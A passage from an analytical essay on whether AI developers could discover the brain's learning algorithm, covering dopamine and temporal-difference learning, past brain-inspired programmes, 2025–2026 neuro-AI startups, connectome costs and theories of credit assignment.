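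Temporal-difference learning is the clearest case of influence in the other direction. It belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The program keeps an estimate, V, of the future reward it expects in each situation. After every step it calculates

error = reward + V(new situation) − V(old situation)

and moves V(old situation) a little in the direction of the error. (Most versions also count distant rewards for slightly less.)

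Suppose a monkey sees a light and then gets juice worth 1. At first V is 0 everywhere, so the juice produces an error of +1. After many repetitions, V(light) reaches 1. The juice then produces no error, because 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The light now produces an error of +1, because it comes without warning. If the light comes on and no juice follows, the error is −1.

Wolfram Schultz recorded this pattern in monkeys' dopamine cells. In 1997 he, Peter Dayan and Read Montague explained it with the algorithm that the computer scientist Richard Sutton had published in 1988. Sutton and his collaborator Andrew Barto had started from psychologists' experiments on how animals learn to expect rewards, but nobody derived the algorithm from recordings of dopamine cells. The match is imperfect because, as Zador and colleagues note, dopamine signals vary more between brain regions than they would if they all carried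 the same error number.

Zador and colleagues describe the algorithm that learns a range of possible rewards as one of several neuroscience-inspired ideas, but DeepMind's researchers published it three years before anyone found a similar code in dopamine cells. Zador and colleagues also trace the attention mechanism in transformers, the type of network behind today's LLMs, to the way the cortex allocates its resources. That link is loose, because Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues introduced the mechanism in 2014 to fix a problem in machine translation, where networks had to compress a whole sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers.

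This history gives modest support to step 6. Engineers have several times found methods the brain also uses without studying the brain, so finding a better algorithm needn't depend on neuroscience. But each idea was only one component, far from a complete method for building general intelligence, and the largest reduction in computation, from convolution, applies mainly to images and similar data.

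### Attempts at the whole algorithm

A few programmes have tried to work out the cortex's general learning method, or to copy the brain in enough detail that the copy would have its abilities.

| Programme | Years | Money | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numenta and the Thousand Brains Project | Since 2005 | Mostly private and undisclosed | A small non-profit develops open-source software |
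| Blue Brain | 2005–2024 | Swiss government funding | Finished; a non-profit continues some of its work |
| Vicarious | 2010–2022 | More than $100 million from investors | Alphabet bought it |
| Human Brain Project | 2013–2023 | About €600 million | Finished; its data and software remain available |
| Intel's Loihi chips | Since 2017 | Undisclosed | Research hardware |

Jeff Hawkins founded Numenta with Donna Dubinsky and Dileep George. Its first theory, Hierarchical Temporal Memory, describes how layers of the cortex might learn sequences. Only about 2% of the model's cells are active at once. Each cell has dendrites that learn to recognise the activity that usually comes just before the cell fires. A cell whose dendrites have just recognised that activity fires first when its input arrives and silences its neighbours. A network that has learned the sequences ABCD and XBCY therefore represents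 C with different cells depending on whether the sequence began with A or X, so it can predict whether D or Y comes next.

Numenta's hierarchical temporal memory learns continuously and without labels, as brains do. Its best use was detecting unusual events in streams of data, such as a server failure, where it was competitive with ordinary statistical methods. Numenta never got anything like general intelligence from it.

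In Hawkins's later theory, every column of the cortex, one of its repeating units, learns complete models of objects, and columns vote on what they are sensing. Someone feeling a cup with one finger has to build up its shape one touch at a time, but with five fingers they can recognise it in one grasp. The Thousand Brains Project is developing software based on this theory, called Monty. In 2025 its researchers reported that Monty could recognise 77 household objects and their orientation by moving a simulated sensor over them, and that it learned them with much less computation than a standard image network. Among these programmes, this result is the closest to the kind of saving predicted from the brain's efficiency, but recognising 77 objects is a very small part of what a toddler can do.

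George left Numenta to start Vicarious with Scott Phoenix. In *Dileep George*, a Lex Fridman Podcast transcript, Fridman describes George's path from Hierarchical Temporal Memory to a new design, the recursive cortical network. This network represents an object's outline separately from its surface, and links neighbouring pieces of outline so that they must fit together. This helps it separate overlapping letters. In 2017 Vicarious reported that the network could solve text CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites use to keep programs out, after seeing a few examples of each letter. On a test of reading text in photographs, it beat deep networks trained on 300 times as much data.

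This was a strong result, although letters are a favourable case, much like the handwritten characters in Omniglot. The company moved into industrial robots, and in 2022 Alphabet bought it for a reported $100 million. By then, large networks trained on far more examples had become very good at reading text in photographs, so few people needed a method that could learn from less data.

Henry Markram's Blue Brain Project took the opposite approach and tried to simulate the brain's biology. In 2009 he said that a detailed model of a human brain was possible within ten years. The project's best-known result, from 2015, was a simulation of about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses in a tiny piece of young rat cortex. A human brain has about 2.8 million times as many neurons. The simulation reproduced several patterns of activity that experimenters had seen in living tissue, but it didn't learn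 to do anything.

Markram also led the early Human Brain Project, which the European Union funded. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter in 2014 saying that its goals were too narrow and its management poor, and the project dropped its central aim of simulating a whole human brain. It produced detailed brain atlases, shared software and two neuromorphic computers, which imitate neurons in hardware. Neither of Markram's projects is much evidence about whether people can find the algorithm, because both tried to copy the brain's parts without first working out what the parts compute.

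Intel's neuromorphic chip, Loihi 2, does arithmetic only when a spike arrives. In 2024 Intel combined 1,152 of these chips into Hala Point, a machine with 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses that draws at most 2,600 watts. It has about one synapse for every 800 in a human brain and uses up to 130 times as much power, although it can run its neurons faster than real ones. Zador and colleagues think such chips save substantial energy when few neurons are active at once. But they add that wider use requires new algorithms designed for the chips, because trimming existing dense networks isn't enough. Neuromorphic chips might help run the brain's algorithm, but researchers would have to discover that algorithm first.

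None of these programmes has produced a system with broad abilities. That should count against the idea that we are close to finding the algorithm, though less than it might seem, because most of them relied on a single theory and used a small fraction of the computation that LLM developers now use. Artificial neural networks also looked like a disappointment for most of the 54 years between Rosenblatt's first learning machine and AlexNet.

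### Sutton's bitter lesson

Sutton himself drew a discouraging conclusion for people who build ideas about the mind into machines. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argues that across 70 years of AI research, general methods that make good use of growing computation have been the most effective by a large margin. He describes the same pattern in several fields, where programs built on researchers' knowledge of the problem improved for a while, then stalled, and were eventually overtaken by search or learning on a much larger scale.

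IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 mainly by searching some 200 million positions a second, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. Search combined with learning from self-play produced the same result in Go about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Vision researchers abandoned hand-designed detectors for edges and other features once deep networks could learn better ones.

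Convolutional networks have built-in assumptions about small image patches, borrowed from the visual cortex. These reduce the training data the networks need, but that advantage matters less when data is plentiful. In 2020, Google researchers applied a transformer to images and left out most of these assumptions. It did worse than convolutional networks after training on 1.3 million images, but better after training on about 300 million.

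Sutton's essay argues against building in researchers' knowledge by hand, so it doesn't count directly against a brain-like learning algorithm. If the cortex starts out nearly random and learns everything with one method, as Byrnes thinks, then it is the sort of general learner that Sutton recommends. The essay's argument applies more strongly to systems such as Hierarchical Temporal Memory, which copied details of the cortex without showing that the details help. Sutton has also criticised LLMs. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said they imitate what people write when they should learn from the results of their own actions.

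But the essay does explain why companies have had little incentive to look for such an algorithm. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a new method that cuts compute tenfold is equivalent to about 17 months of growth. A developer may prefer to buy more chips, which is expensive but nearly certain to work. A thousandfold cut would be equivalent to more than four years of growth, and no company would ignore that if it believed it could find one. A company could also run the better algorithm on the larger cluster.

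### Renewed interest in 2025 and 2026

Zador and colleagues argue that scaling alone is unlikely to fix three weaknesses of today's AI: it struggles with physical tasks, stops learning after training, and uses too much energy and data. They recommend giving AI several memory systems that learn at different speeds, generating starting weights from a compact set of rules instead of at random, and building hardware that skips silent neurons. Within ten to twenty years, they aim for a machine that matches today's large clusters while using less than a kilowatt.

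Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) give a longer account of the same workshop in *NeuroAI and Beyond*. They suspect that an AI needs a body to become generally intelligent, but they count simulated bodies, which Byrnes also expects developers to use. This requirement therefore may not be a serious obstacle to training an AGI on a few chips.

Both papers make a reasonable case for more research, but they are weak evidence that it will succeed, because people in the field wrote them and neither presents a brain-inspired system that outperforms LLMs at general tasks. Zador and colleagues also warn that five-year projections in fast-moving fields tend to be too optimistic.

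In January 2026, investors put $180 million into Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco company that Ben Spector, Asher Spector and Aidan Smith founded in late 2025. According to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, the company thinks people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as data-efficient as current models, and it is considering new training goals and possibly a replacement for gradient descent. Its estimate is on the high side. A comparison of words alone put the gap for Llama 3.2 3B at 22,000 to 300,000 times, and counting what people see as data would narrow it further.

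In October 2026 the company raised another $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation, according to *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. The company has no product yet. Part of its current work is rewriting the software that runs Nvidia's chips, and Asher Spector said that even 10% more performance from each chip would be very valuable. He is probably right, but this work is ordinary engineering and has little to do with learning from less data.

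Flourish is more directly interested in the brain. Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who helped create Internet Explorer, founded it in 2025 with the former Amazon executive Rob Williams. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports that the company plans to study cortical columns with electron microscopes in its own laboratory and expects a breakthrough within five years. The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think* adds that the company wants to design new AI architectures and leave chip-making to others.

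Flourish says that a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as the brain to process information, and it hopes to cut that by more than a factor of ten. The figure of 30 is close to 35, the ratio of an H100's 700 watts to the brain's 20. If it comes from that ratio, it compares only power ratings, which are little evidence about the brain's algorithm.

The Astera Institute, a non-profit co-founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, has made the longest commitment. In December 2025 Astera (2025) announced more than $600 million over ten years for a neuroscience programme led by Doris Tsao, who is known for her work on how the brain represents faces. She suspects that the brain builds its picture of the world by combining elementary units according to rules, as a language combines words according to grammar. Her team plans to record these units and then test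 the theory by writing new combinations into the brain. Astera hopes this will lead to AI that is "orders of magnitude more efficient".

Two months later, Dileep George left Google DeepMind to run Astera's AGI research. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) commits more than $1 billion to the effort over a decade and calls the field underexplored relative to its potential. It isn't clear whether that sum includes the money for Tsao. Astera's *Neuro-AI* says that its AI teams don't have to publish results, and that they measure progress on tasks where people still do much better than the best AI.

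None of these organisations has yet publicly shown a system that learns broad skills from about as much data as a human gets. They have had little time, and Astera doesn't have to publish, which could make its progress hard to see. Their combined funding is around $3 billion, some of it spread over ten years, while Zador and colleagues estimate that industry invests hundreds of billions of dollars in AI each year.

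### Would somebody have found it already?

One objection, which Byrnes associates with Paul Christiano, is that a much more efficient algorithm would be worth a fortune, so if one were within reach, it seems odd that nobody has it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely arrive in a sudden breakthrough that could have happened many years earlier. He lists as exceptions wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat that attracted wide attention in 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also mentions causal inference, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework.

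These examples show that people can miss a simple idea for a long time, but most are poor comparisons for AI. Hardly anyone was paid to invent a better suitcase, and the torpedo bat moves some of the wood to where the batter usually hits the ball, which may help a little. Bitcoin relied on techniques that cryptographers had known for years, and few cryptographers were trying to create a currency.

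Nuclear energy is the best parallel, because the gain was enormous and physicists were working hard on the atomic nucleus. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome split uranium atoms in 1934 without realising it, and chemists in Berlin identified the fission four years later. But four years is short compared with the eighty or so since McCulloch and Pitts published their model of the neuron.

The strength of the objection depends on how hard people have looked for the algorithm. McCaleb claims that the field is underexplored, which would help explain why the algorithm is still missing. Byrnes says that people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex, and that the algorithm hasn't been found because the problem is hard. If he is right, the algorithm could still exist, but the next few years of work are less likely to find it. Both explanations can be partly true, since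 neuroscientists spent most of that money on biology and medicine, and few of them were trying to build a learning machine.

Byrnes also answers people who expect any new paradigm to be another variety of machine learning. He points to a 2020 OpenAI study that compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network. The LSTMs predicted words near the start of a passage about as well, but fell behind on later words, even at larger sizes. So algorithms can differ in how much skill they gain from added size. But the study doesn't show that one algorithm can be a thousand times better than another in this respect, and the improvement from LSTMs to transformers was much smaller.

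Others expect LLM agents to discover the new paradigm themselves, as part of the gradual automation of AI research. Byrnes doubts this and thinks LLMs will help researchers as Google and the programming library PyTorch already do. He also thinks that what happens after the discovery matters more to his argument than who makes it.

### How often new paradigms arrive

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asks how long it would take to replace LLMs if they can't reach AGI. His answer depends on how far back in AI's history researchers would have to go. He dates neural networks to the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron to 1967, modern deep learning to 2010 and transformers to 2017. LeCun thinks the first AGI may use deep learning but not LLMs, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks it will combine deep learning with something else.

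To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. Transformers have lasted nine years, so he gives nine more for an advance of that size, and sixteen for one as large as deep learning. The rule follows from assuming that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between two discoveries. If t years have passed since the last one, the chance that the next comes within x years is

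x ÷ (t + x)

This probability reaches 25% after three years if t = 9, and after a little over five years if t = 16. Alexander concludes that even people who insist that a new paradigm is needed should give a 25% chance that it arrives within three to five years.

He also argues that the rule can hold even if later discoveries are harder, because the number of AI researchers has grown very fast and AI itself will start to contribute. He adds that developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, which developers of a new paradigm could skip because the large clusters already exist.

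The estimate is sensitive to the choice of clock. Alexander starts his from the last successful paradigm, which makes sense for a new paradigm of any type. For the brain's own general learning algorithm, one could equally start from 1943, when researchers first wrote down how networks of neurons might compute:

| Clock starts | Years elapsed | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
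| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 36% | 74% |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 24% | 61% |
| Numenta (2005) | 21 | 19% | 54% |
| First artificial neurons (1943) | 83 | 6% | 23% |

Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years is plausible under the first three clocks and optimistic under the last. The rule is also crude. In 2009, 42 years after the multi-layer perceptron and a year before deep learning arrived, it would have put the median date for the next advance at 2051.

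Alexander's argument is strongest against people who dismiss AGI as remote because LLMs might fail, and much weaker as evidence about efficiency. He expects AI companies to ignore new paradigms while LLMs keep improving with scale. If that improvement stops, he expects them to try existing proposals, after which progress would resume at about the old rate. His base rate would count a paradigm that did only this as a success, although it would use as much computation as the one it replaced. Transformers and deep learning both relied on large increases in computation, so the dates when they appeared are weak evidence for when anyone will learn to do without such increases.

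## Can the brain's learning algorithm be worked out from its wiring and activity?

Most of the programmes in the last section began with a theory of the cortex and had little data to test it against. Neuroscientists now have much more data, including a map of every neuron in a fly's brain and recordings of hundreds of neurons at once in mice performing tasks. If the brain's learning algorithm can be worked out from such data, finding it could be mainly a matter of money and time. But a wiring map shows a brain after it has learned, and AI developers would want to copy how it learned.

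### Making a connectome

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a piece of nervous tissue and the synapses between them. To make one, researchers stain the tissue with heavy metals, set it in resin and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick. They photograph each slice with an electron microscope, which shows a neuron's finest branches and the synapses along them. Software then aligns the pictures and traces each cell from slice to slice. Google's tracing network starts at a single pixel and works outward to the rest of the cell (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). Other programs find the synapses and identify which neuron sends signals and which receives them.

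The last stage is proofreading, in which people correct the software's mistakes. This is slow because one error can cut off a large branch or fuse two neurons into one. Proofreading the latest map of a fly's central nervous system took the equivalent of 44 years of one person's work, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

| Map | Year | Cells | Synapses |
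|---|---|---|---|
| Nematode worm | 1986 | 302 neurons | about 7,000 |
| Fruit fly larva, brain | 2023 | 3,000 neurons | about 550,000 |
| Adult female fruit fly, brain (FlyWire) | 2024 | 139,255 neurons | 54.5 million |
| Mouse visual cortex, one cubic millimetre (MICrONS) | 2025 | 200,000 cells of all types | 523 million |
| Adult male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 2026 | 166,700 neurons | 125 million |

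The synapse counts depend on what researchers include. The usual figure for FlyWire is 54.5 million, as in Science News' *Scientists have traced all 54.5 million connections in a fruit fly's brain*, but a 2023 preprint of *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* gives about 130 million for the same animal. The higher figure covers everything the software detected, and the lower one probably leaves out doubtful synapses and those on fragments that nobody could assign to a neuron. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* uses a stricter threshold and counts 2.7 million connected pairs of neurons.

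MICrONS is the map most relevant to AI. The American intelligence agency IARPA began funding it in 2016, hoping to improve machine learning by reverse-engineering the cortex. According to Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero*, the researchers showed videos to a mouse and recorded the activity of neurons in a cubic millimetre of its brain, then cut the same tissue into 25,000 slices. They can therefore look up both what a neuron responded to and which neurons it connects to. The work took more than 150 scientists seven years. It produced an excellent dataset for neuroscience, but so far it has not led to a learning algorithm that AI companies use.

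### What a whole mouse would cost

A mouse brain is about 500 times the size of the MICrONS sample, and a human brain is roughly 1,000 times larger again, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *From the BRAIN Director*. The Allen Institute has funding to map ten cubic millimetres as an intermediate step (*Projects launch to map brain connections in mouse and macaque*). *Scaling connectomics*, a 2023 report from the medical charity Wellcome, recommends a goal of mapping a whole mouse brain in 10 to 15 years, which means between 2033 and 2038.

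Estimates of the cost of mapping a mouse brain's wiring differ by a factor of several hundred. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, gives Wellcome's 2023 figures for a mouse with 70 million neurons. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and proofreading another $7 billion to $21 billion. The low end of the proofreading range matches recent work on larval zebrafish, which the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* puts at roughly $100 per neuron, or $7 billion for 70 million neurons. At the speed achieved for the male fly, proofreading a mouse would take about 18,500 person-years, and it would probably take longer because mouse neurons are longer and have more synapses.

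Nearly all the possible savings are therefore in proofreading. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit developing cheaper methods, estimates that proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the total cost. The group wants each neuron to carry its own combination of proteins, a barcode that lets software recognise two separated pieces as the same cell. In an article for IFP, a think tank in Washington, Adam Marblestone and Andrew Payne say that methods like this could bring the cost of a mouse connectome down to nearer $30 million, or about 43 cents per neuron. Payne co-founded E11 Bio, so the estimate is probably optimistic, but proofreading is the kind of task AI has been getting better at quickly.

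Another approach, Connectome-seq, maps connections without a microscope. Technology Networks' *RNA Barcoding Technique Maps Brain Circuits* describes how each neuron makes its own RNA barcode and carries copies to its synapses. Researchers then isolate the synapses and sequence the pairs of barcodes in them. They have mapped more than 1,000 mouse neurons this way. The method shows which cells connect but not their shapes.

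Even at 43 cents per neuron, mapping a human brain with 86 billion neurons would cost $37 billion. That cost probably doesn't matter much for the argument from the brain, because mapping a mouse brain would be enough if Zador is right that the human brain uses no principle a mouse's brain lacks.

### Recording a brain at work

A wiring map shows which neurons could affect each other. To find out what the neurons do, researchers have to record their activity. The most widely used tool for this across deep brain regions is Neuropixels, a silicon needle thinner than a hair with hundreds of recording sites along its length.

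In 2025 the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium of neuroscience groups, published the largest survey made with these needles. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and a mouse turned a small wheel to bring it to the middle and earn sweetened water. Sometimes the patch was so faint that the mouse had to rely on which side had come up more often lately. Twelve laboratories trained 139 mice on this task and recorded signals from 621,733 neurons in 279 brain areas, using 699 needle insertions.

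Signals related to movement and reward appeared almost everywhere. The mouse's expectation about which side was more likely also appeared in many areas, including ones that handle the first stages of vision. These findings make it harder to find a decision-making module and copy it.

The survey is also much sparser than its total of 621,733 neurons suggests. Each insertion picked up about 890 neurons on average, and only about 75,700 of the total met the consortium's strictest standard for separating one cell from its neighbours. Those 75,700 equal about 0.1% of the neurons in one mouse's brain and are spread over 139 animals, so nobody can trace how activity passed from one of these cells to the next throughout a brain. The mice had also learned the task before the recordings began, so the data contain little about how they learned it.

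The MICrONS team used a microscope to record far more neurons at once, with a protein that glows when a cell is active, but the glow fades too slowly to show exactly when each spike occurred. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, no one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to pick out single spikes.

### From wiring to function

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) have the best evidence that wiring can reveal what a circuit does. They built a model of the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 64 types of cell connected as in the connectome. The connectome doesn't show how quickly each type of cell responds or how strong each type of synapse is, so they used deep learning to adjust about 700 unknown numbers until the network could estimate motion in video clips. They trained the model without any recordings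 from flies, but its cells behaved much like the real ones in 26 earlier studies.

This result is impressive, especially because the model could have failed in so many ways. But the researchers needed more than the wiring. They knew from decades of experiments that this circuit detects motion, and they could express that goal as a number to optimise. Nobody can do the same for a patch of human cortex that helps plan a career. The researchers also used backpropagation to find the unknown numbers, so the model doesn't show how a fly's own synapses get their strengths.

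The worm shows how hard it is to work from a wiring map without a clear goal to optimise. Its connectome is tiny and was mapped 40 years ago, but nobody can predict from it how the worm will behave, and current models reproduce only particular behaviours, such as crawling. This is partly because the map doesn't show whether a synapse excites or inhibits, or how strongly. Francesco Randi and colleagues (2023) stimulated the neurons in the worm's head one at a time and watched how the others responded. The responses differed from what the anatomy predicted, partly because worm neurons also affect each other through chemicals that travel outside synapses. The cortex relies more on fast signals at synapses, so its maps may be more informative than the worm's, though they would have the same gaps.

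To see what neuroscientists could learn from perfect data, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the field's standard methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in several early home computers, in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They had a complete wiring diagram of its 3,510 transistors, the equivalent of a full connectome, and could simulate the chip and record every transistor as it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. When they removed transistors one by one, they found some that only Donkey Kong needed. These transistors performed some basic operation that the other two games happened not to use, though a neuroscientist might have taken them to be specialized for Donkey Kong. The methods found many patterns, but none led to what an engineer would consider an explanation of the chip, such as its division into registers, an arithmetic unit and an instruction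 decoder.

A processor is a poor model of a brain in some ways, since it doesn't learn and can fail completely when it loses one part. But the comparison is fair on the main point, that more data won't help much without ideas about what to look for. For example, Jonas and Kording got their wiring diagram from hobbyists who had photographed a 6502 chip and traced its circuits, and an engineer who knows what an adder looks like can find the adder in that diagram. Machine learning has given neuroscientists many more candidate algorithms than they had in 1986, which is a good reason to expect more from maps of the cortex than people got from the map of the worm.

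### What a map leaves out about learning

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024) points out that a fly can navigate over long distances and form long-term memories with 10^5 neurons. Its brain must therefore contain rules for changing synapses, but the connectome doesn't show them. A strong synapse between two cells might have grown because the cells were often active together, because strengthening it had reduced some error, or because a reward had followed, or it might have been strong from birth. All four histories can produce the same map. Electron microscopy can't compare the synapse before and after a change, because the animal has to be killed before its brain can be imaged.

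Zhuokun Ding and colleagues (2025) used MICrONS's matched data on wiring and activity to show that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect to each other. We would expect this if cells that fire together strengthen their connections. But Ding and colleagues found the same pattern in artificial networks trained with backpropagation, so the pattern doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of learning.

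The strongest evidence that wiring maps can help explain learning comes from the elephantnose fish, which senses its surroundings with electric pulses and has to ignore the signal that its own pulse produces. Part of its hindbrain learns to predict that signal and subtract it. In September 2026 a team led by Columbia University published a connectome of this circuit and used it to model how the learning works. Januszewski and Jain, whose Google group helped to make the map, call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in any vertebrate brain. But the model relied on earlier experiments. In 1997 Curtis Bell and colleagues activated cells on both sides of a synapse in this region at different intervals and measured how the synapse changed. The Columbia-led team therefore used the map to explain how a known learning rule operates in a circuit whose function was already known.

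Some researchers now measure learning rules directly in the cortex. William Wright and colleagues (2025) followed individual synapses in mice over the days in which the animals learned to press a lever. Synapses on a neuron's lower dendrites tended to strengthen when they were active together with the neuron's own spikes, while those on its upper dendrites tended to strengthen when they were active together with neighbouring synapses, whether or not the neuron fired. Synapses on the same neuron were therefore following at least two rules. This suggests that the algorithm is less simple than one might hope, but evidence of this kind could eventually identify it.

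### Which synapses should change?

Any learning system with many layers has to work out which of its connections contributed to a mistake. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Backpropagation solves it exactly. Suppose an output is the sum of two neurons' activity, with weights of 2 and −1, and it should have been 0.5 higher. Backpropagation multiplies the error by each weight, so the first neuron receives a signal of +1 and the second a signal of −0.5. Each neuron then adjusts its own incoming synapses:

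change in synapse = learning rate × incoming activity × signal

(The full formula also includes how sensitive the neuron is to its input at that moment.) With more layers, the same step repeats backwards through the network.

The brain can't easily do this, because the signal to each neuron depends on the weights of synapses further along (2 and −1), and real synapses carry signals mainly one way. A second set of fibres could carry errors back, but they would need the same weights as the forward ones, and nobody has found anything that keeps them matched.

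One group of theories proposes that the brain approximates backpropagation. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that a network can learn even if the weights that carry error signals backward are random and never change. Learning from these signals gradually brings the forward weights into line with the backward ones. The method works on small problems, but in 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that it did much worse than backpropagation on a large collection of photographs. Later versions, in which the backward weights also learn, came close to matching backpropagation. In another theory of this kind, feedback slightly changes a neuron's activity, and its synapses learn from the difference between its activity before and after.

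Predictive coding is a different theory, in which each level of the cortex predicts the activity of the level below, and the lower level sends up only the error in that prediction. In 2017 James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed that a network like this can come close to backpropagation's results using only information available at each synapse. Some cells in the retina respond most strongly to unexpected input, but Zador and colleagues describe the direct evidence for the theory as "still contested".

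In the simplest theories of how the brain learns, connections between neurons change based on local activity alone, or on local activity plus one signal shared across the whole brain, such as a pulse of dopamine after a reward. There is good biological evidence for such rules, but a single reward signal carries very little information about which neurons contributed to the reward. If a million neurons each vary a little and the brain learns only whether the overall result was better or worse, the variation in the other neurons obscures the effect of any one neuron, and the number of trials needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons. A brain that learned only this way would probably need far more experience than people get.

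Which theory is right matters a lot to the argument from efficiency. If the brain approximates backpropagation, AI developers already have a more exact version of its learning rule, and the brain's advantage must come from somewhere else, such as what the cortex tries to predict, how its areas connect, or how people choose their experiences. If the brain assigns credit in some other way that learns as well from far less data, that rule could be much of what Byrnes expects people to find.

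### A test of backpropagation's signals

In *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (May 2026), Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues looked for backpropagation's signals in people, using two existing sets of brain recordings. In one, four people had looked at 22,500 pictures while sensors outside the head measured their brains' magnetic fields, which shows when brain activity happens. In the other, eight people had each looked at 10,000 photographs in a scanner that measures blood flow, which shows where the activity happens.

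The researchers ran the pictures through DINOv3, a vision network from Meta that learns without labels, and saved each layer's activity and its gradient, the error signal that backpropagation would use to change the layer. They then tested how well a weighted sum of the activity, or of the gradient, could predict the brain's response to the same picture.

As expected, the ordinary activity of early layers best predicted the first visual areas and the earliest responses, and that of later layers best predicted higher areas and later responses. If the brain sent errors backwards, the gradients should have matched its responses in the reverse order in time, starting with the last layer, after the forward pass had finished. But the gradients of all layers matched best at about the same moment, when the last layer's ordinary activity also matched best. Their spatial order was wrong too, with late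 layers' gradients matching early visual areas.

Raugel and colleagues conclude that brains and deep networks probably learn in fundamentally different ways. That seems too strong for this evidence. The correlations between a brain area's position and its best-matching layer were weak, at 0.35 for ordinary activity and −0.27 for gradients, so position accounted for about 12% and 7% of the variation. The gradients came from DINOv3's errors on its own training task, and a person looking at the same picture may be trying to predict something else. The participants were adults who were mostly just looking, so there may have been little learning to detect. Neither type of recording can resolve individual synapses, as the researchers acknowledge, or distinguish the layers of the cortex, where some theories expect the error signals to be.

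Gradients did, however, predict some brain activity that the network's ordinary activity couldn't, mostly in higher visual areas between 0.5 and 1.7 seconds after the picture appeared. This also held on average across eight networks of different designs. Something in the brain may therefore resemble an error signal, even if it doesn't travel in the order that backpropagation predicts. The study is modest evidence against the brain running a layer-by-layer backward pass, but it doesn't rule out most of the looser approximations of backpropagation.

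### Would old papers supply the details?

Byrnes doesn't expect neuroscientists to need a complete map of the brain. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that once people understand in broad outline how the brain works things out, they will be able to draw on a "neuroscience overhang" of 100,000 existing papers about the details. Developers of brain-like AGI who got stuck could look up the trick the brain uses and add it to their system. This is one of his reasons for thinking that little work separates the first impressive results from superintelligence.

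The history of dopamine supports Byrnes, because Sutton's algorithm quickly made sense of recordings that Schultz already had. Byrnes's own work is another example, since he has no laboratory and works from published papers. His framework divides the brain into a part that learns from experience, which includes the cortex, and a part that steers the learning with innate drives. In Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, Marblestone praises it as a remarkable synthesis. With a useful framework, researchers can clearly learn more from papers that have already been published.

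The record in computer vision is less encouraging. By 2012, when AlexNet showed that deep convolutional networks work well, developers had an outline that came partly from the visual cortex, along with about fifty years of papers on that part of the brain. If such papers could quickly supply the missing details, they probably would have done so here. AlexNet did include one such detail, a step in which strongly active units suppress their neighbours, as real neurons do. Two years later, Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman found that the step didn't improve their networks and used extra memory and time. Most of the improvements that mattered, including ways to train much deeper networks, came from engineers trying things out. Byrnes could reply that convolutional networks learn by backpropagation, so tricks that suit the brain's algorithm wouldn't work in them. That may be true, but then the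 literature would help only people whose outline is already close to the brain's.

Much of the literature is also unreliable. In 2013 Katherine Button and colleagues estimated that a typical neuroscience study had about a 21% chance of detecting a real effect of the size being studied, and small studies that do detect an effect tend to overestimate its size. When 70 teams analysed the same brain scans for a 2020 paper, they disagreed about several of the basic conclusions. Developers could test an idea from the literature by adding it to their system and seeing whether it learned better, which is much faster than running another animal experiment, but they would still have to sort through many false leads.

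The most serious gap in the literature concerns how synapses in the cortex change while an animal learns. Far fewer papers cover this than cover which cells respond to what, because until recently few laboratories could measure it. Wright and colleagues' finding that one neuron uses several learning rules came out only in 2025. The argument from efficiency depends mostly on the learning rule, so if the missing details are about that rule, a developer might find little about them in the existing literature.

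Byrnes's claim seems plausible for innate drives, the connections between brain areas and the types of cell in each area, where the literature is large and fairly consistent. But the claim applies only once someone has the outline, and everyone who has tried to find the outline has had access to the 100,000 papers.

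## Is the brain close to the best that engineering could achieve?

The brain's learning algorithm would be less valuable if engineers could easily do better. Evolution had to build brains from proteins and salt water, and it could only modify animals that already existed. Some researchers nevertheless think the brain is close to the best that physics allows. Others estimate that an AI could use the same amount of computation at least ten thousand times more effectively. Engineers' past attempts to outdo biology give a rough idea of what to expect.

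### Wings, leaves and muscles

AI Impacts (2020) compared how far various animals and aircraft can carry their own weight on a given amount of energy. Converted into the joules needed to move one kilogram one kilometre, its results are:
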